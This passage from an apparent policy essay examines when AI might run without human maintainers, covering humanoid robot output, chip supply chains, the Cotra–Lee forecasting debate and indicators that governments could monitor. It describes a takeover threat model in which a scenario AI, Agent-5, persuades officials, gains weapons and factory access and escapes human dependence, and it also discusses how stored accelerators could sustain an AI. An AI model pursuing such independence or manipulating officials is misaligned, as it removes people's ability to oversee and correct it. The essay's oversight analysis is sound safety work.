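Even the lowest count is far more than the 2,000 or so robots that would be enough to do the manual work in a compact core built around one steel mill. But today's robots are not capable of that work. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German institute that studies China, quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. Most of these humanoids are in small trials with limited tasks. They struggle to fit small parts or assemble cables, and in many impressive videos they follow a fixed program or a person controls them remotely. Denain and Rivière add that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

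Robot arms are far more common, with about 570,000 made in 2025, but most stay in one place and do one job. Robot factories also need many workers. Agility, an American company, plans to employ 500 people at a plant intended to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, not counting those who make the parts.

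Companies are also building data centers with their own power, such as the solar-powered site in Nevada and Google's complex in Texas. These data centers and racks designed for robots are the parts of a core that ordinary investment is already providing.

### What companies have little reason to build

A company would lose a lot of money by storing spare accelerators for decades. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. That is five doublings in ten years, so a chip stored for those ten years would have cost about 32 times as much as the same computing power bought at the end of them. A business does better to buy a few spares and order more later.

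A large data center could supply its own spare accelerators. If an AI ran only a few hundred of them and kept the rest switched off, it would have replacements for as long as the unused ones stayed usable. Any company that builds a data center with 100,000 accelerators creates this reserve without intending to. The site would not have a similar reserve of pumps, robot joints and batteries, because it needs far fewer of them and its owners would not keep decades' worth of spares.

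There is also little demand for small chip plants that could supply an AI, because large plants make advanced chips more cheaply. Companies have little reason to develop a prototyping line like Minimal Fab into a complete supply chain for a few servers.

The last human jobs may survive for similar reasons. In the debate with Cotra, Lee predicted that companies would automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire someone for the rest and then expand the whole system. If one technician keeps a large factory running, replacing that person saves little money. Cotra expects AI companies' demand for chips to push automation further, at least where a shortage of skilled workers delays new plants.

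The market is much more likely to produce a large core than a small one. A small core has to rely on simple chips, few products and old spares, which are all bad business. Companies seeking growth would automate the existing economy piece by piece until it needed hardly any people.

Those pieces are also far apart. Chinese companies make about 97 percent of the world's humanoids (Stanciuc, 2026, *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*), and their suppliers are often in the same industrial districts. But MERICS reports that most major Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's products in some way, and that one German and two Japanese companies supply 90 percent of certain precision screws. American companies own most of the AI computing power. Most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the machines for making them come from the Netherlands.

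In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario than *AI 2027*, this division continues. Between 2028 and 2030, China is five times ahead in energy, talent and robots but five times behind in capital and computing power.

Distance is a small problem for a repairing core, since someone could ship a few dozen robots and their spare parts to a data center in a week or two. But it is a serious problem for a growing core, because a robot factory in China could not keep running without screws from Germany. The special zones in *AI 2027* solve this by putting new factories close together. No known site in late 2026 combined robot production, chipmaking and its own power supply.

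### When AI might stop needing people

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence in early 2026 that it might happen within five. She expects companies to automate software work and physical work in parallel while AI becomes much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay AI's use in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once it is capable enough. The industry faces little regulation and likes new technology, and AI companies could take over suppliers' work if the suppliers were slow to automate.

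She also sees a route without humanoids, in which a superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee disagrees with her about how quickly such an AI could invent radically new technology.

Lee, whose middle estimate is 50 years, points out that physical technology has repeatedly taken longer than people expected. Ten years before the debate, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. Waymo's cars now work, but the company will still need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. Lee also notes that a cut finger heals, which no manufactured hand can do. Matching the human body might take a different kind of technology and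 decades of research.

Cotra said she would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stopped improving. Lee said he would move his earlier if humanoids became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair sooner than he expects. He thinks companies will prefer simpler machines for as long as people are available to help them.

Counterpoint's count of humanoid robots for early 2026 was up nearly 300 percent on the year before, but the robots are still expensive for what they do. According to MERICS, a typical Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, and a factory would need to pay no more than about 160,000 yuan to recover its money in two years. There is also little public evidence on how long the robots last, which was Lee's main concern.

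Factories could probably make enough robots within Cotra's ten years if the robots became useful soon. Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable at the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. If production then doubled every year, factories would make another 70 to 130 million robots by the end of 2035. Lee estimates that reaching such numbers would take 10 to 20 years from a good prototype. So the date depends more on when robots can do most manual work and how long they last than on how fast factories can expand.

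The date also matters because running without human maintainers is one of the four requirements for extinction in the RAND Corporation's 2025 analysis. Agent-5 meets the other three first. It is persuading officials by late 2027 and has access to weapons and factories in 2028, but neither it nor its successor can run without people until late 2029. If events followed that order, governments that measured only whether AI could run without people would get their warning roughly two years after they had lost control.

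### What governments could watch

Kokotajlo and colleagues note that large data centers are easy to notice when they discuss how countries might enforce an AI treaty. A robot economy would be even more visible if it grew as large as Turchin thinks it must. Governments would find it harder to tell when an ordinary, profitable industry had stopped needing its workers.

Cotra wants a map of everything AI depends on. Researchers would record which jobs people and machines do at each step, and track how many people AI still needs. A fall from tens of millions to a few thousand would be alarming even if the number never reached zero.

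Robot statistics would have to improve first, since current counts of humanoids differ by a factor of two. Parts might be easier to track than finished robots. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output of reducers is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, so reducer production would have to expand before the robot industry could grow much larger.

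Unprofitable purchases could also be a sign that a core is being built. A company that sells computing has little reason to store decades' worth of pump seals and robot joints, or to build a small, inefficient chip plant beside its data center. Military demand, fear of a trade war or another innocent reason could explain this spending, but a regulator would have good reason to ask about it.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a policy proposal written as another scenario. In its "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would publicly declare its AI computing infrastructure, and all new training runs would stop for a time. When training resumed, the leading companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access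 to their models.

The plan is also meant to keep AI progress reversible. China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each side could quickly move to seize the other's if the agreement collapsed. The owner would then destroy its computers to stop its rival from taking them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centers is a good idea only if this threat is reliable, inspections work and secret AI projects are a serious concern.

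Plan A would not preserve AI's dependence on human labor. The economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. People would therefore build most of a growing core under the agreement, at close to the pace in Binder's model. Their safety would depend on inspections, the ability to destroy the computers and another decade of research into making AI trustworthy.
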